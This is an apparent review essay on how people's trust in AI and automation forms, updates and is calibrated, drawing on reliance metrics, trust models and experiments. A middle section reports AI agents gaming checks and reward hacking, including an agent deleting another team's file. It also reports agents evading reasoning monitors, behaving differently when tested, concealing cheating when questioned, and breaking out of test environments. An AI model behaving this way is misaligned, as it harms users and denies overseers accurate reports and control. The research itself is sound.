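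Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, describe a contradiction in published experiments. Teams that do worse than the AI alone seem to rely on it too little, yet most of their mistakes come from accepting its wrong advice. Guo and colleagues define reliance as how often the person follows the AI when the two disagree, and they resolve the contradiction by separating two kinds of loss. Reliance loss is the performance lost by following the AI too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss is the performance lost by following it in the wrong cases, compared with someone who follows it equally often but in the best cases.

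Suppose each question has two possible answers and the person's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. Her best policy is to follow the AI on routine cases and herself on rare ones, which makes her right 92% of the time and means following the AI in 66% of disagreements. If she instead followed it in a random 66% of disagreements, she would be right only 84.6% of the time. She would still be relying on the AI the right amount, so the whole loss of 7.4 percentage points would be discrimination loss.

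Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law school admission test questions with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Participants did follow it more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. The main calculation exaggerates this loss because its ideal decision-maker has hindsight about each question, but a more cautious version led to the same conclusions. The labels can also mislead. A person who always follows the AI because she cannot tell when she should has a reliance loss and no discrimination loss, although her real problem is poor discrimination.

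### Counting the reward lost

Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, also measure miscalibration by the losses it causes. Their trust calibration distance is the total reward a team would have earned by making the best decision every time, minus the total it did earn.

They then try to reduce it with a contextual bandit, a learning algorithm that uses information about the situation to choose among several options and adjusts its later choices based on the reward it observes. The information here is the details of the case, the AI's opinion and the human's or team's opinions. The algorithm estimates the best answer before the team acts, and an opinion that matches the estimate is one to trust in that case, whether it came from the AI or a person.

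Henrique and Santos tested this on records from three earlier experiments, about speed dating, released defendants and bowel lesions. In the bowel lesion experiment, 21 endoscopists had diagnosed lesions from videos, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Counting one point for each right diagnosis and minus one for each wrong one, the maximum score was 8,619. The endoscopists scored 5,979 with the AI's help, 2,640 below the maximum. The AI alone scored 6,303, and the most successful bandit algorithm scored about 7,858. Across the three sets of records, Henrique and Santos report increases in reward of 10% to 38%.

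These increases come from the best of three algorithms, and a different one did best on each set of records. A poor choice could be worse than no help, since one algorithm earned 960 points on some of the dating data, compared with the 1,537 that the human-AI teams had earned without help. The method also needs prompt and accurate feedback on each outcome, which a doctor or a judge may not get for years. Henrique and Santos have not yet shown the algorithm's indications to people making live decisions, who would have to decide how much to trust them.

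The distance counts every bad decision as misplaced trust. In the earlier example, the person who chooses perfectly between her own answer and the AI's is still right only 92% of the time. If each right answer earns one point, her distance would be eight points per hundred questions, although no change in her trust could reduce it. Some of the algorithm's gains may also have come from better prediction rather than better trust, because on the records about defendants it could propose a risk estimate that neither the person nor the AI had given.

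Henrique and Santos acknowledge that they use reliance as a stand-in for trust, and the other behavioural measures have the same weakness. If the engineer sensibly refuses to let a 95% reliable AI act on a live system and the AI turns out to be right, her refusal counts as underreliance even though her trust is accurate. Someone who overestimates his own ability will have a low RAIR whatever he thinks of the AI. To separate these causes, researchers need to ask people in each case how likely they think the AI is to be right and how likely they are to be right themselves, then record what they do.

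### Does calibrated trust give the best decisions?

Better-calibrated trust helps only if a person has a better alternative when she doubts the AI. Steyvers and colleagues simulated the effect of matching a model's wording to its internal confidence. People's estimates of whether the model was right became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers did not become more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects. When participants overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

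A different problem arises when the person and the AI draw on the same evidence. She may then count that evidence twice, once as her own and once as the AI's, an error called correlation neglect. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, published a model of it in November 2026. Each party holds some pieces of evidence for or against an answer and adds them up. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. A person who ignores the overlap decides by the sum

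her evidence + β × the AI's evidence,

where β stands for her trust. At β = 1 she takes the AI's stated probability at face value, which is the calibrated level because the model assumes that those probabilities are accurate. Below 1, she undertrusts the AI.

Suppose she has 30 equally informative pieces of evidence and is right 84.1% of the time on her own. The AI has ten pieces, nine of which she already has, and is right 71.8% of the time. If she takes its report at face value, the model's equations put her at 83.1%, which is worse than working alone. More generally, if H and A are the amounts of evidence that she and the AI have, the best trust for someone who ignores the overlap is

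β = H × (1 − λ) / (H − λ × A).

In this example the result is one-seventh, which brings her to 84.2%. The most accurate decisions come from trust far below the calibrated level.

This exception to the value of calibration is narrow. The best β is below 1 only when the AI has less evidence than the person. If the AI has more, undertrust makes her decisions worse. Calibrated trust also does little harm, since in the model her accuracy at β = 1 is never more than about 1.4 percentage points below her accuracy without the AI. Undertrust helps only by offsetting a failure to allow correctly for the overlap, and someone who allows for it correctly does best with β = 1. Kong and colleagues also suggest training AI systems to supply what people lack, which would reduce the overlap.

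The model was applied to 2,199 answers from 315 people in ChatBench, an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two language models from 2024, GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82% with an AI's help. The estimated β was 0.285, so people gave the AI's evidence little more than a quarter of the weight it deserved. The estimated overlap was only 0.071 for GPT-4o and 0.127 for Llama-3.1-8b. The data ruled out people ignoring the overlap completely, but did not establish how far they allowed for it.

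ChatBench therefore does not test the case in which undertrust helps. At a β of 0.285, a person who ignores the overlap would have to share more than 86% of the AI's evidence before its help could harm her, and both AIs were more accurate than the people they helped. The low β may reflect a failure of resolution rather than a distrustful attitude. Kong and colleagues estimated the strength of the AI's evidence from its accuracy over as many as 50 attempts at each question, but participants saw only one response. They may have given the AI too little weight because they could not tell which of its answers were reliable.

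Kong and colleagues also simulated what better calibrated trust would have achieved. When a person and the AI disagreed, a statistical rule chose the answer more likely to be right, given the person's stated confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule chose the AI's answer in about 92% of disagreements, while participants did so in 70%, and it raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time. With Llama-3.1-8b, the rule was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the participants. Kong and colleagues attribute this to people being able to read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning, which the rule could not do.

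## What trust is based on

People can know more about a partner than its record of right and wrong answers. The people in ChatBench could also read the AI's reasoning, and other users know who made a system or what it is for. Lee and See sort such information into three bases of trust, which Lee and Moray proposed in 1992. Performance is what a system does, process is how it works, and purpose is why its designers made it.

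Suppose the engineer from the earlier examples is deciding how far to trust an AI system with technical questions. She knows that it answered 95 of her last 100 questions correctly (performance). She may also know that it looks things up in the manufacturer's manual (process) and that the developer built it to solve customers' problems rather than to sell them spare parts (purpose).

Lee and See match these bases to ability, integrity and benevolence, the three parts of trustworthiness in Mayer and colleagues' model of trust between people. A colleague has ability if she has the skills for the task, integrity if she keeps to principles that the person trusting her accepts, and benevolence if she wishes that person well. Lee and See see a similar pattern in a 1985 study of close relationships by Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, and in the way Zuboff's mill workers came to trust their computers.

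| Basis | Question about an AI system | Between colleagues | In close relationships | In the paper mills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | What does it do, and how reliably? | Ability | Predictability | Trial and error |
| Process | Does its way of working suit the task? | Integrity | Dependability | Understanding |
| Purpose | What did its designers want it to do? | Benevolence | Faith | Leap of faith |

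The match is loosest between process and integrity. A person of integrity keeps to her principles even when she could gain by breaking them, whereas an algorithm only has to suit the situation. The boundaries between the bases are also unclear. Lee and See include predictability in their definition of performance, but count it as process when they classify a 1967 study by Jennings.

People seem to distinguish between the bases to some extent. In Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant rated their trust on three scales, one for each basis. Changes in the plant's performance explained more of the variation in the performance ratings than in the other two. Whether a fault was present affected the process ratings most.

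### Inferring one basis from another

People rarely have information of all three kinds, so they infer what is missing. If the AI keeps answering correctly, the engineer may conclude that its method is sound, and then that its developer meant it to help people like her. Conversely, if she knows that the developer built it for her type of equipment, she may expect it to use the right manuals and therefore answer correctly.

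Trust suffers when such an inference clashes with what the person sees, or when two bases conflict. Lee and See cite a 1978 study by Gabarro in which trust suffered especially when a manager's actions contradicted his stated intentions. Good evidence on one basis may also fail to settle doubts about another. For example, a company that enforces strict procedures to show it is reliable may gain no trust from people who mainly worry about its values.

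Trust that has only one basis is fragile because one surprise can remove that basis. If the engineer knows only that the AI has usually been right, a run of wrong answers leaves her with no reason to trust it. If she also knows that it works from the manuals, she may trace the errors to an outdated manual and doubt the AI only about the machine that manual covers. Rempel and colleagues similarly argued that trust based on a partner's motives is less fragile than trust based only on reliable behaviour.

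Having several bases for trust makes it sturdier only if they come from separate information. Suppose an engineer infers from an AI's correct answers alone that its process is sound and its purpose is good. She seems to have three reasons to trust it, but she loses all three if the answers turn out to be wrong.

Trust that rests on a single basis can also last too long. The officers of the Royal Majesty trusted the GPS because of its record, and they kept trusting it after it had switched to dead reckoning. Attention to process, or how the GPS was working out the ship's position, might have warned them, because the receiver's screen showed the switch.

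### Weighing, classifying and feeling

Lee and See describe three processes through which the same information can affect trust. In the analytic process, a person weighs the evidence, for example by estimating how likely the AI is to be right and how serious an error would be. In the analogical process, the person judges a partner by its category, role or reputation. For example, people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the profession. In the affective process, feelings influence trust, such as unease when a machine does something unexpected.

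Judging trustworthiness by category takes less effort than weighing evidence, but it depends on whether the category still applies. In a 2002 study by Malhotra and Murnighan, people whose roles had been defined by a binding contract trusted each other much less once the contract was gone. A user who thinks of a new AI system as a kind of search engine may expect it to fail as search engines do, and be unprepared when it fails in other ways.

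Lee and See hold that feeling influences trust the most of the three. Their first reason is that no one can completely understand a complex partner, and emotions direct a person's limited attention to what needs it.

Lee and See also draw on brain research by Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues, who studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead. The patients could still reason normally but made poor decisions. In a gambling task, they responded to immediate prospects and neglected long-term consequences. Healthy participants showed a change in skin conductance, a physical sign of emotion, before risky choices, and began to avoid these choices before they recognised them as risky. Lee and See conclude that emotion may be critical when people decide whether to rely on automation, even when they have time to think. Citing a 2001 review by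 Loewenstein and colleagues, they add that feelings influence analysis more than analysis influences feelings.

The gambling evidence looks weaker now. In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis* (2004), Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the task with more detailed questions and found that participants who chose well could nearly always report which options were better. Feelings may still have guided their choices, but the task no longer shows that those feelings came before knowledge.

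Evidence about machines is mostly indirect. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis by Hancock and colleagues in which a system's performance was the strongest predictor of trust. This is compatible with Lee and See, because performance is information and feeling is a way of responding to it. A person who has watched a system make errors may distrust it because she calculates its error rate or because it makes her nervous. But the result counts against the idea that mood and manner usually outweigh a system's record.

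Fernando and colleagues also cite studies in which people under stress or heavy workload trusted a system less, and they argue that this can happen even when the system performs correctly. There is therefore fairly good evidence that feelings affect trust in machines, but not that they dominate it. To test whether they do, researchers would have to vary a system's accuracy and its manner separately and compare the effects.

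### Trust before any experience

According to Rempel and colleagues, trust in close relationships begins with predictable behaviour, moves on to dependability and ends in faith. Bonnie Muir expected trust in machines to develop in the same order, but when she and Moray tested this in 1996, they found that faith mattered early on, followed by dependability and then predictability. The operators had read a description of what the automation was for, and they began with high trust in its purpose.

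Lee and See resolve the contradiction by treating performance, process and purpose as kinds of information rather than stages. Trust starts from whatever information a person has. Someone can watch a new colleague work for months before forming a view of his motives, while the buyer of a machine often has a clear statement of its purpose but no record of its performance. An engineer who reads that an AI system "answers questions about industrial pumps" has already begun to trust it, perhaps correctly, based on the seller's description.

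People can also base their trust on a system's reputation instead of their own experience, and that reputation can be wrong. False alarms normally make people slower to respond to warnings. In a 1995 study by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller, gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this effect.

A system's manner also affects how people respond to it. Clifford Nass and his colleagues found that dominant people tended to prefer software that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this", while submissive people preferred "Perhaps you should do this". Neither phrase indicates whether the advice is good. Responses to a design can also vary with culture. Karvonen's 2001 comparison of online shoppers found that Finns, Swedes and Icelanders all trusted a simple design, but Finns were the most wary of a complex one and Icelanders the most trusting.

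A person's general inclination to trust has most influence at this stage, when the situation is ambiguous, and less as the relationship develops.

Meyerson, Weick and Kramer introduced the term "swift trust" in 1996 for trust that forms quickly in temporary groups, whose members have to work together before they know each other. Fernando and colleagues apply the idea to emergency response, where a person may have to work immediately with an unfamiliar AI system. In their account, people trust the system provisionally, based on its role and apparent competence, and quickly lose that trust if it behaves unclearly or inconsistently. Their paper proposes a design for such systems but does not test it.

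Swift trust is reasonable when a role gives some guarantee of how its holder will behave. A hospital can put a nurse it has never employed on a ward at short notice because a licensing body has examined her and can revoke her license. The label "AI coding agent" is a much weaker guarantee, because systems sold for the same job can behave very differently.

### What purpose means for an AI agent

Loyalty, benevolence and shared values are central to trust between people, and all of them require intentions. Because automation has no intentions of its own, Lee and See warn that findings about trust between people may not apply to it, and they consider the designers' intent instead. This works well for an autopilot, whose engineers specify how it should respond to each change in altitude or heading. The pilot then only has to know what the engineers built it for and whether he is using it for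 that purpose.

The substitute works less well for AI agents. Developers train them partly by rewarding results, and an agent can learn to obtain the reward without doing what its developers meant, which is called reward hacking. In one test by the security company Gray Swan, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. The agent would have passed a check of free disk space alone, but it had deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and it finished without filing a report.

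Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Of the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Small differences between the best models mean little because the estimates are imprecise. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 4.1%, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

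To judge whether a model will do its tasks honestly, a user needs to look at that particular model's conduct. The makers of all these models presumably wanted honest work, so a user could not have predicted from stated purpose which models would cheat. The maker's name would not have helped either, because models from the same company behaved differently. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, about an eighth of the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5.

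The conduct of AI systems has become harder to interpret. An engineer who sees an autopilot hold its altitude a thousand times can infer that its control system works. But an AI agent that passes a thousand automated checks may have solved the problems or found ways around the checks. The record looks the same either way, so someone has to examine the work itself to tell which happened.

Asking an agent whether it cheated may not reveal that it did. The UK's AI Security Institute used an AI monitor to look for attempted cheating in agents' reasoning and actions during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), every model tried to cheat at least occasionally, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The institute treats these rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. When questioned afterwards,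 models often failed to admit that they had tried to cheat.

### When the partner recognises a test

A second difficulty is that an agent may behave differently when it recognises a test. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least in Gray Swan's tests, but OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), found that it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) notes that in some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

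A simple calculation shows why such recognition matters. Suppose the engineer thinks it equally likely that an agent aims at what she wants or that it aims only at passing checks. An agent of the first kind never cheats. An agent of the second kind cheats in 20% of runs, except that it always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share *a* of tests, and the runs are independent, the chance that it completes *n* test runs without cheating is

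(1 − 0.2 × (1 − a))ⁿ.

The table shows what she should conclude after 25 runs without cheating.

| Share of tests such an agent recognises | Chance that it completes 25 runs without cheating | Probability that her agent is of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 7% | 7% |
| 90% | 60% | 38% |
| All | 100% | 50% |

If such an agent never recognises a test, she can almost rule it out after 25 clean runs. If it recognises 90% of tests, she would need about 276 clean runs to be equally sure. If it recognises every test, she learns nothing about its aims from any number of clean runs, and her estimate stays at the initial 50%.

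OpenAI's finding makes the low cheating rate weaker evidence about what GPT-6.2 Astra will do in ordinary use. It does not show that the model is an agent of the second kind. Recognising a test could even make an agent less careful, if it concludes that nothing real is at stake.

A model that avoids cheating may still not do what the user wants. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new models took fewer improper actions than their predecessor in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Mowshowitz judges that Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will reward, which may differ from what the user meant. He bases this on users' reactions rather than measurement, but a test for cheating could easily miss such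 a fault.

An agent's behavior can also depend on what its teammates do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat cheated themselves. On a different problem, with no teammates' submissions in view, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A clean record from solo work is therefore poor evidence of how an agent will behave in a team.

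The engineer can still use a track record to predict results on similar tasks under similar conditions, particularly if she has checked the answers herself. But she can no longer safely infer from good results that the method is sound and the purpose is good.

### Whether trust is the right concept

Some writers think it is a mistake to speak of trusting machines. Annette Baier's essay *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) argues that trust differs from mere reliance because it can be betrayed, not just disappointed. Kant's neighbours could set their clocks by his daily walk, but if he had slept in, he would have disappointed them without betraying them. Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) applies this kind of distinction to AI, arguing that people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them, because the systems have no emotions and cannot bear responsibility for what they do.

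Talk of rogue agents, or of betrayed trust, can also draw attention away from decisions made by people. When AI agents broke out of their test environments in 2026, many reports described them as going "rogue". Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, calls this an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. In one of the incidents, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months without disclosing it.

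The objection holds for one meaning of trust. Lee and See quote two definitions from the sociologist Bernard Barber: the expectation that others will perform their roles competently, and the expectation that they will meet a moral duty to put someone else's interests first. Only a being that can have duties can satisfy the second. Lee and See's own definition requires only that the agent can help or fail the person who depends on it.

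Researchers still need a word for the attitude that Lee and See describe. The engineer may form it from a product description before she has relied on the system, and it may be too high or too low. Her reactions may also be partly social, whatever kind of machine the system is. In a 2002 brain-imaging study by Rilling and colleagues, people played a game in which both players could cooperate or cheat. Cooperation activated one brain region with both human partners and computers that responded cooperatively, and a second region only with human partners.

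The dispute over intentions is harder to settle, but much of it makes no practical difference to an engineer. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that agents reason explicitly about fooling the grader and sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat even while referring to them. In an analysis it cites, 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, and models often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. An engineer can doubt that such an agent has intentions like a person's and still expect it to look for shortcuts when nobody is checking. Judging an AI agent's purpose therefore means predicting which results its behavior will tend towards in situations no one has tested.

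Under this reading, people remain morally responsible. If the engineer gives an agent access to shared files and it deletes another team's work, she trusted it too much, but the people who built and deployed it are still responsible for what it did.

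## How experience of a partner changes trust

Trust may begin with a seller's description, but experience then changes it. Lee and See describe this as a loop in which trust leads a person to rely on a system, and seeing how it performs raises or lowers her trust. The loop can correct a wrong first impression, but a person who distrusts a system may stop using it and never find out that it works.

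How much people can learn about a system they are not using depends on how much of its working they can see. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) gives the examples of a radar and a photocopier. Air traffic controllers can see how a radar is working even when they do not accept its information, but people have to use a photocopier's automatic sorter to find out whether it works. Similarly, a doctor can compare an AI's reading of a scan with her own without relying on it, but she learns little about an AI agent that books appointments until she lets it book some.

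### The pasteurisation-plant experiments

In a 1992 study, Lee and Moray measured how trust changes from one trial to the next. Operators ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant and could use automatic controllers or do the work by hand. Each person completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after every trial (described in Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023, *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*).

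In some trials, a fault made the plant deliver a different amount from what the operator had set. *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* (Raeth and Reising, 1998), which adapted the work for fighter cockpits, reports average fault sizes of 15%, 20%, 30% and 35%. With a 35% fault, a pump set to 100 units might deliver about 65 or 135.

Lee and Moray fitted the ratings with an equation that predicts trust after a trial, T(t), from trust after the previous trial, T(t−1), and from fault size, F, and plant performance, P, in both trials. F is coded from 0 (no fault) to 4, and P is a percentage of the best possible performance.

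T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.296 F(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t−1)

The first term represents inertia, since more than half of the old trust carries over into the new. The next two terms describe the effect of faults. A current fault lowers trust at once. The term for the previous fault is positive because that fault has already lowered T(t−1), and the term cancels part of the drop that would otherwise carry forward. The last two terms do the same for performance, with the signs reversed.

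Suppose performance is steady at 80%, which gives a trust of 9.1. If the largest fault occurs in one trial but performance stays at 80%, trust falls to 6.2, then rises to 8.6 and 8.8 in the next two trials. If the fault also cuts performance to 60% in that trial, trust falls to 4.9, then rises to 8.2 and 8.6. Operators therefore responded both to the fault itself and to the juice they lost because of it. Moray later told Raeth and Reising that adding trials further back did not improve the fit.

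Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that the model does not explain why trust should be a simple sum of these terms. They also point out that it applies only where someone can measure faults and performance in the same way. The equation predicts that trust will return to its old level once a fault has gone, but trust did not recover fully in the 1992 experiment. The equation has no term for whether the operator could see that the controller was working again.

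Lee and Moray's later work connected trust to operators' behaviour. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports a similar time-series model that combined trust with self-confidence and a bias for each individual. The model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used three automatic controllers, and it also described operators' behaviour in a further experiment with different faults. The individual biases matched people's general attitudes to automation.

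Part of the model's good fit may come from habit, so these high percentages do not show that trust explains most of reliance. According to Gao and Lee, the model also included the operator's previous use of automatic control. People who used a controller in one trial tended to use it in the next, whatever they thought of it.

### Why lost trust may not return

A simpler rule shows how trust can get stuck. Suppose that after each trial

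new trust = 0.6 × old trust + 0.4 × observed capability.

An operator's trust in a controller is 0.9, which matches its capability, and her self-confidence is 0.7. She relies on whichever she trusts more. A fault then cuts the controller's capability to 0.3 for a single trial. The table compares a controller she can always see with one she can see only while using it.

| Trial | Controller's capability | Trust if always visible | Trust if visible only in use |
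|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Fault | 0.3 | 0.660 | 0.660 |
| First trial after | 0.9 | 0.756 | 0.660 |
| Second trial after | 0.9 | 0.814 | 0.660 |

Her trust in the controller is now 0.66, below her self-confidence of 0.7, so she switches to manual control. If she can still see how the controller performs, one good trial raises her trust above 0.7 and she switches back. Otherwise she gets no new information, so her trust stays at 0.66 and she stays in manual control. If her self-confidence is accurate, that one fault leads her to give up 0.2 of capability in every later trial.

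A colleague with a self-confidence of 0.65 would have kept using the controller, seen it recover and ended up with a trust level of almost 0.9. Small differences between people can therefore grow into large ones. This may be why some operators in such experiments relied almost entirely on automation and others hardly at all, as Lee and See found.

Inertia also delays the operator's response to a real decline in capability. Right after the fault, her trust is 0.66 although the controller's capability is 0.3. If the fault were permanent and she had to keep using the controller, she would overtrust it for several more trials. Her trust has low temporal specificity, so it is too high after a decline and too low after a recovery.

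Gao and Lee simulated this difference between visible and invisible automation. Their model updates trust with a weighted average like the one above, and simulated operators switch between automatic and manual control only when the gap between trust and self-confidence passes a threshold. The automatic controller performed better than manual control except during a period of faults. Operators who could always see the automation's capability tended to return to it after the faults ended. Those who could see its capability only while using it were more likely to stay with manual control.

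Gao and Lee suggest that this explains conflicting results from real experiments. Trust in Lee and Moray's pump controller did not recover fully, whereas participants in two other studies went back to automation as soon as it had recovered. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it on people. Their model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variation in reliance among 24 people running a similar plant, but they chose some of its settings to fit those data. Every four-minute trial also began under automatic control, which gave participants a fresh look at the automation each time, so the experiment included no case in which they could not observe it.

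A distrustful operator who avoids using an automatic controller gets no new evidence about it. One easy remedy is to begin each shift under automatic control, so that every day the operator sees a little of what the controller can do. Some operators will look for evidence themselves, and Lee and See mention some who knowingly give up some performance to learn how a system behaves. Trust may also recover without any evidence, since in Gao and Lee's model a belief that receives no new information drifts back towards its starting value. An operator who began with a high opinion of the controller might try it again because the memory of a fault had faded.

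### Counting successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, treat trust as a running count of evidence. One number, α, stands for the evidence that a robot will succeed, and another, β, for the evidence that it will fail. Together they define a beta distribution, a standard way of describing uncertainty about a probability. The model's prediction of trust is the average of that distribution,

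α / (α + β).

Each success adds wˢ to α, and each failure adds wᶠ to β. These weights differ from person to person, and for most people the weight of a failure is larger.

Suppose someone begins with α = 8 and β = 2, which gives a trust of 0.80, and weights a failure three times as heavily as a success (wˢ = 1 and wᶠ = 3). A success raises her trust to 9/11, or 0.82, while a failure lowers it to 8/13, or 0.62. After the failure, she needs 12 successes in a row to get back to 0.80.

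Only part of this imbalance comes from the unequal weights. If she weighted successes and failures equally, a failure would still lower her trust to 0.73 and take four successes to undo. Someone who expects success 80% of the time learns more from a failure than from another success. So trust falling faster than it rises does not by itself show that people are unfair to machines.

Unequal weights do cause lasting undertrust. After many tasks with a robot whose reliability is r, trust settles at

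r × wˢ / (r × wˢ + (1 − r) × wᶠ).

If a person gives successes and failures equal weight, her trust settles at the robot's reliability, r, which is perfect calibration. If she gives failures triple weight, her trust settles at 0.57 for a robot that is 80% reliable and 0.86 for one that is 95% reliable. More experience does not correct this, because she gives every new failure the same excessive weight. This interpretation assumes that people intend their trust ratings as probabilities, which they may not.

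Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' pictures for threats. An automatic detector that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time gave them warnings, and the participants reported their trust after each of 100 trials. The researchers fitted the model to each person's first ten reports, using the other 38 people's data as a guide, then updated it with one more report every ten trials. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's equation and 0.139 for a third model.

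The beta model did better partly because most people's trust varied early on and then settled, a pattern the model reproduces and the other two do not. The regular trust reports also helped, since the model's error rose to 0.085 when it received one only every 25 trials. Because trust settles, simply carrying forward a person's last report might also have worked quite well, but Guo and Yang did not compare the model with this method.

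The model did not suit two groups, which Guo and Yang call oscillators and disbelievers. The oscillators' trust kept swinging up and down, and the four disbelievers reported very low trust almost throughout. A system that used the model to estimate its user's trust would need to recognise such users.

After a failure by a partner with a long record, trust falls much less under the beta model than under the weighted average. After 100 tasks with an 80% reliable robot, the person above has a trust of 0.59, and under the beta model one more failure lowers it by only about 0.01. If the robot broke down completely, her trust would fall below 0.5 only after nine failures in a row. Under the weighted average, one complete failure would lower it from 0.59 to 0.35. The beta model is therefore less affected by bad luck but slower to reflect a breakdown. Guo and Yang assume that the robot's reliability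 never changes, but on the Royal Majesty the automation's reliability changed within an hour of sailing.

### Which failures do the most damage

Lee and See report that a system's worst behaviour strongly influences trust, and that bad experiences also outweigh good ones in trust between people. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) supports this with a robot that helped people with two construction tasks. When the robot delivered materials successfully, trust rose well above its starting level. A failure then lowered it by 19.5 points to 57.0, below that starting level. In the other task, a failure lowered trust by 20.1 points. An apology with a sad face restored 44% and 38% of the losses.

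Even when a single failure lowers trust more than a single success raises it, total losses can be smaller than total gains if failures are rare enough or something keeps restoring trust. In the computer simulation described in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026), each failure lowered a simulated worker's trust more than a success raised it, but the ratio of trust lost to trust gained over whole runs was only 0.07 to 0.55. The ratio was about 1.5 in the research on real people that Kalluri used as a benchmark. The simulated teams had ways to repair trust that never stopped working, and these may have been too effective, because trust was highest in the scenario with an unreliable robot, where only 33.4% of tasks succeeded.

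A failure harms trust more when it comes early. In a 1998 study by Fox and Boehm-Davis, which Lee and See cite, people who first met a system at low reliability trusted it less and used it less even after it had improved. Trust held up better when reliability started high and then declined. Neither updating rule predicts this on its own. In the weighted average, the effect of an early failure fades within about ten trials, and the beta model gives the same final trust regardless of the order of successes and failures. The loop between trust and use can explain the result, since people who distrust a system early see less of its later improvement. Expectations also matter. Dzindolet and colleagues found that people who expected automation to be perfect could stop using it when they discovered that it was not.

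AI agents show a similar effect in how they treat each other. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), language-model agents played an escape game in teams of four. Each agent knew the answer to one puzzle, and the team needed all four answers to escape. An agent could pay a coin to check a teammate's puzzle. It could also submit the answers without checking, but it died if any were wrong. If nobody submitted, the game eliminated one agent at random. Three agents ran on the model under test, and the fourth was a scripted partner whose errors Chen controlled.

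Chen compared each model with a version of itself that remembered nothing from earlier games. The table shows the average number of checks per game. In the last column, the partner was wrong in the first game and right in the next ten.

| Model | No memory | Partner always right | Partner wrong only in the first game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
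| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

One early failure eliminated the reduction in checking for Gemini 3.1 Pro and part of it for Opus and GPT-5.1. It made no difference to the number of checks for Sonnet. These results come from only five to ten runs per model and condition, so small differences mean little. Chen also measures behaviour, which Lee and See would class as reliance rather than trust. The early failure had a lasting effect even though these agents, unlike operators who stop using a system they distrust, could learn about their partner without using it.

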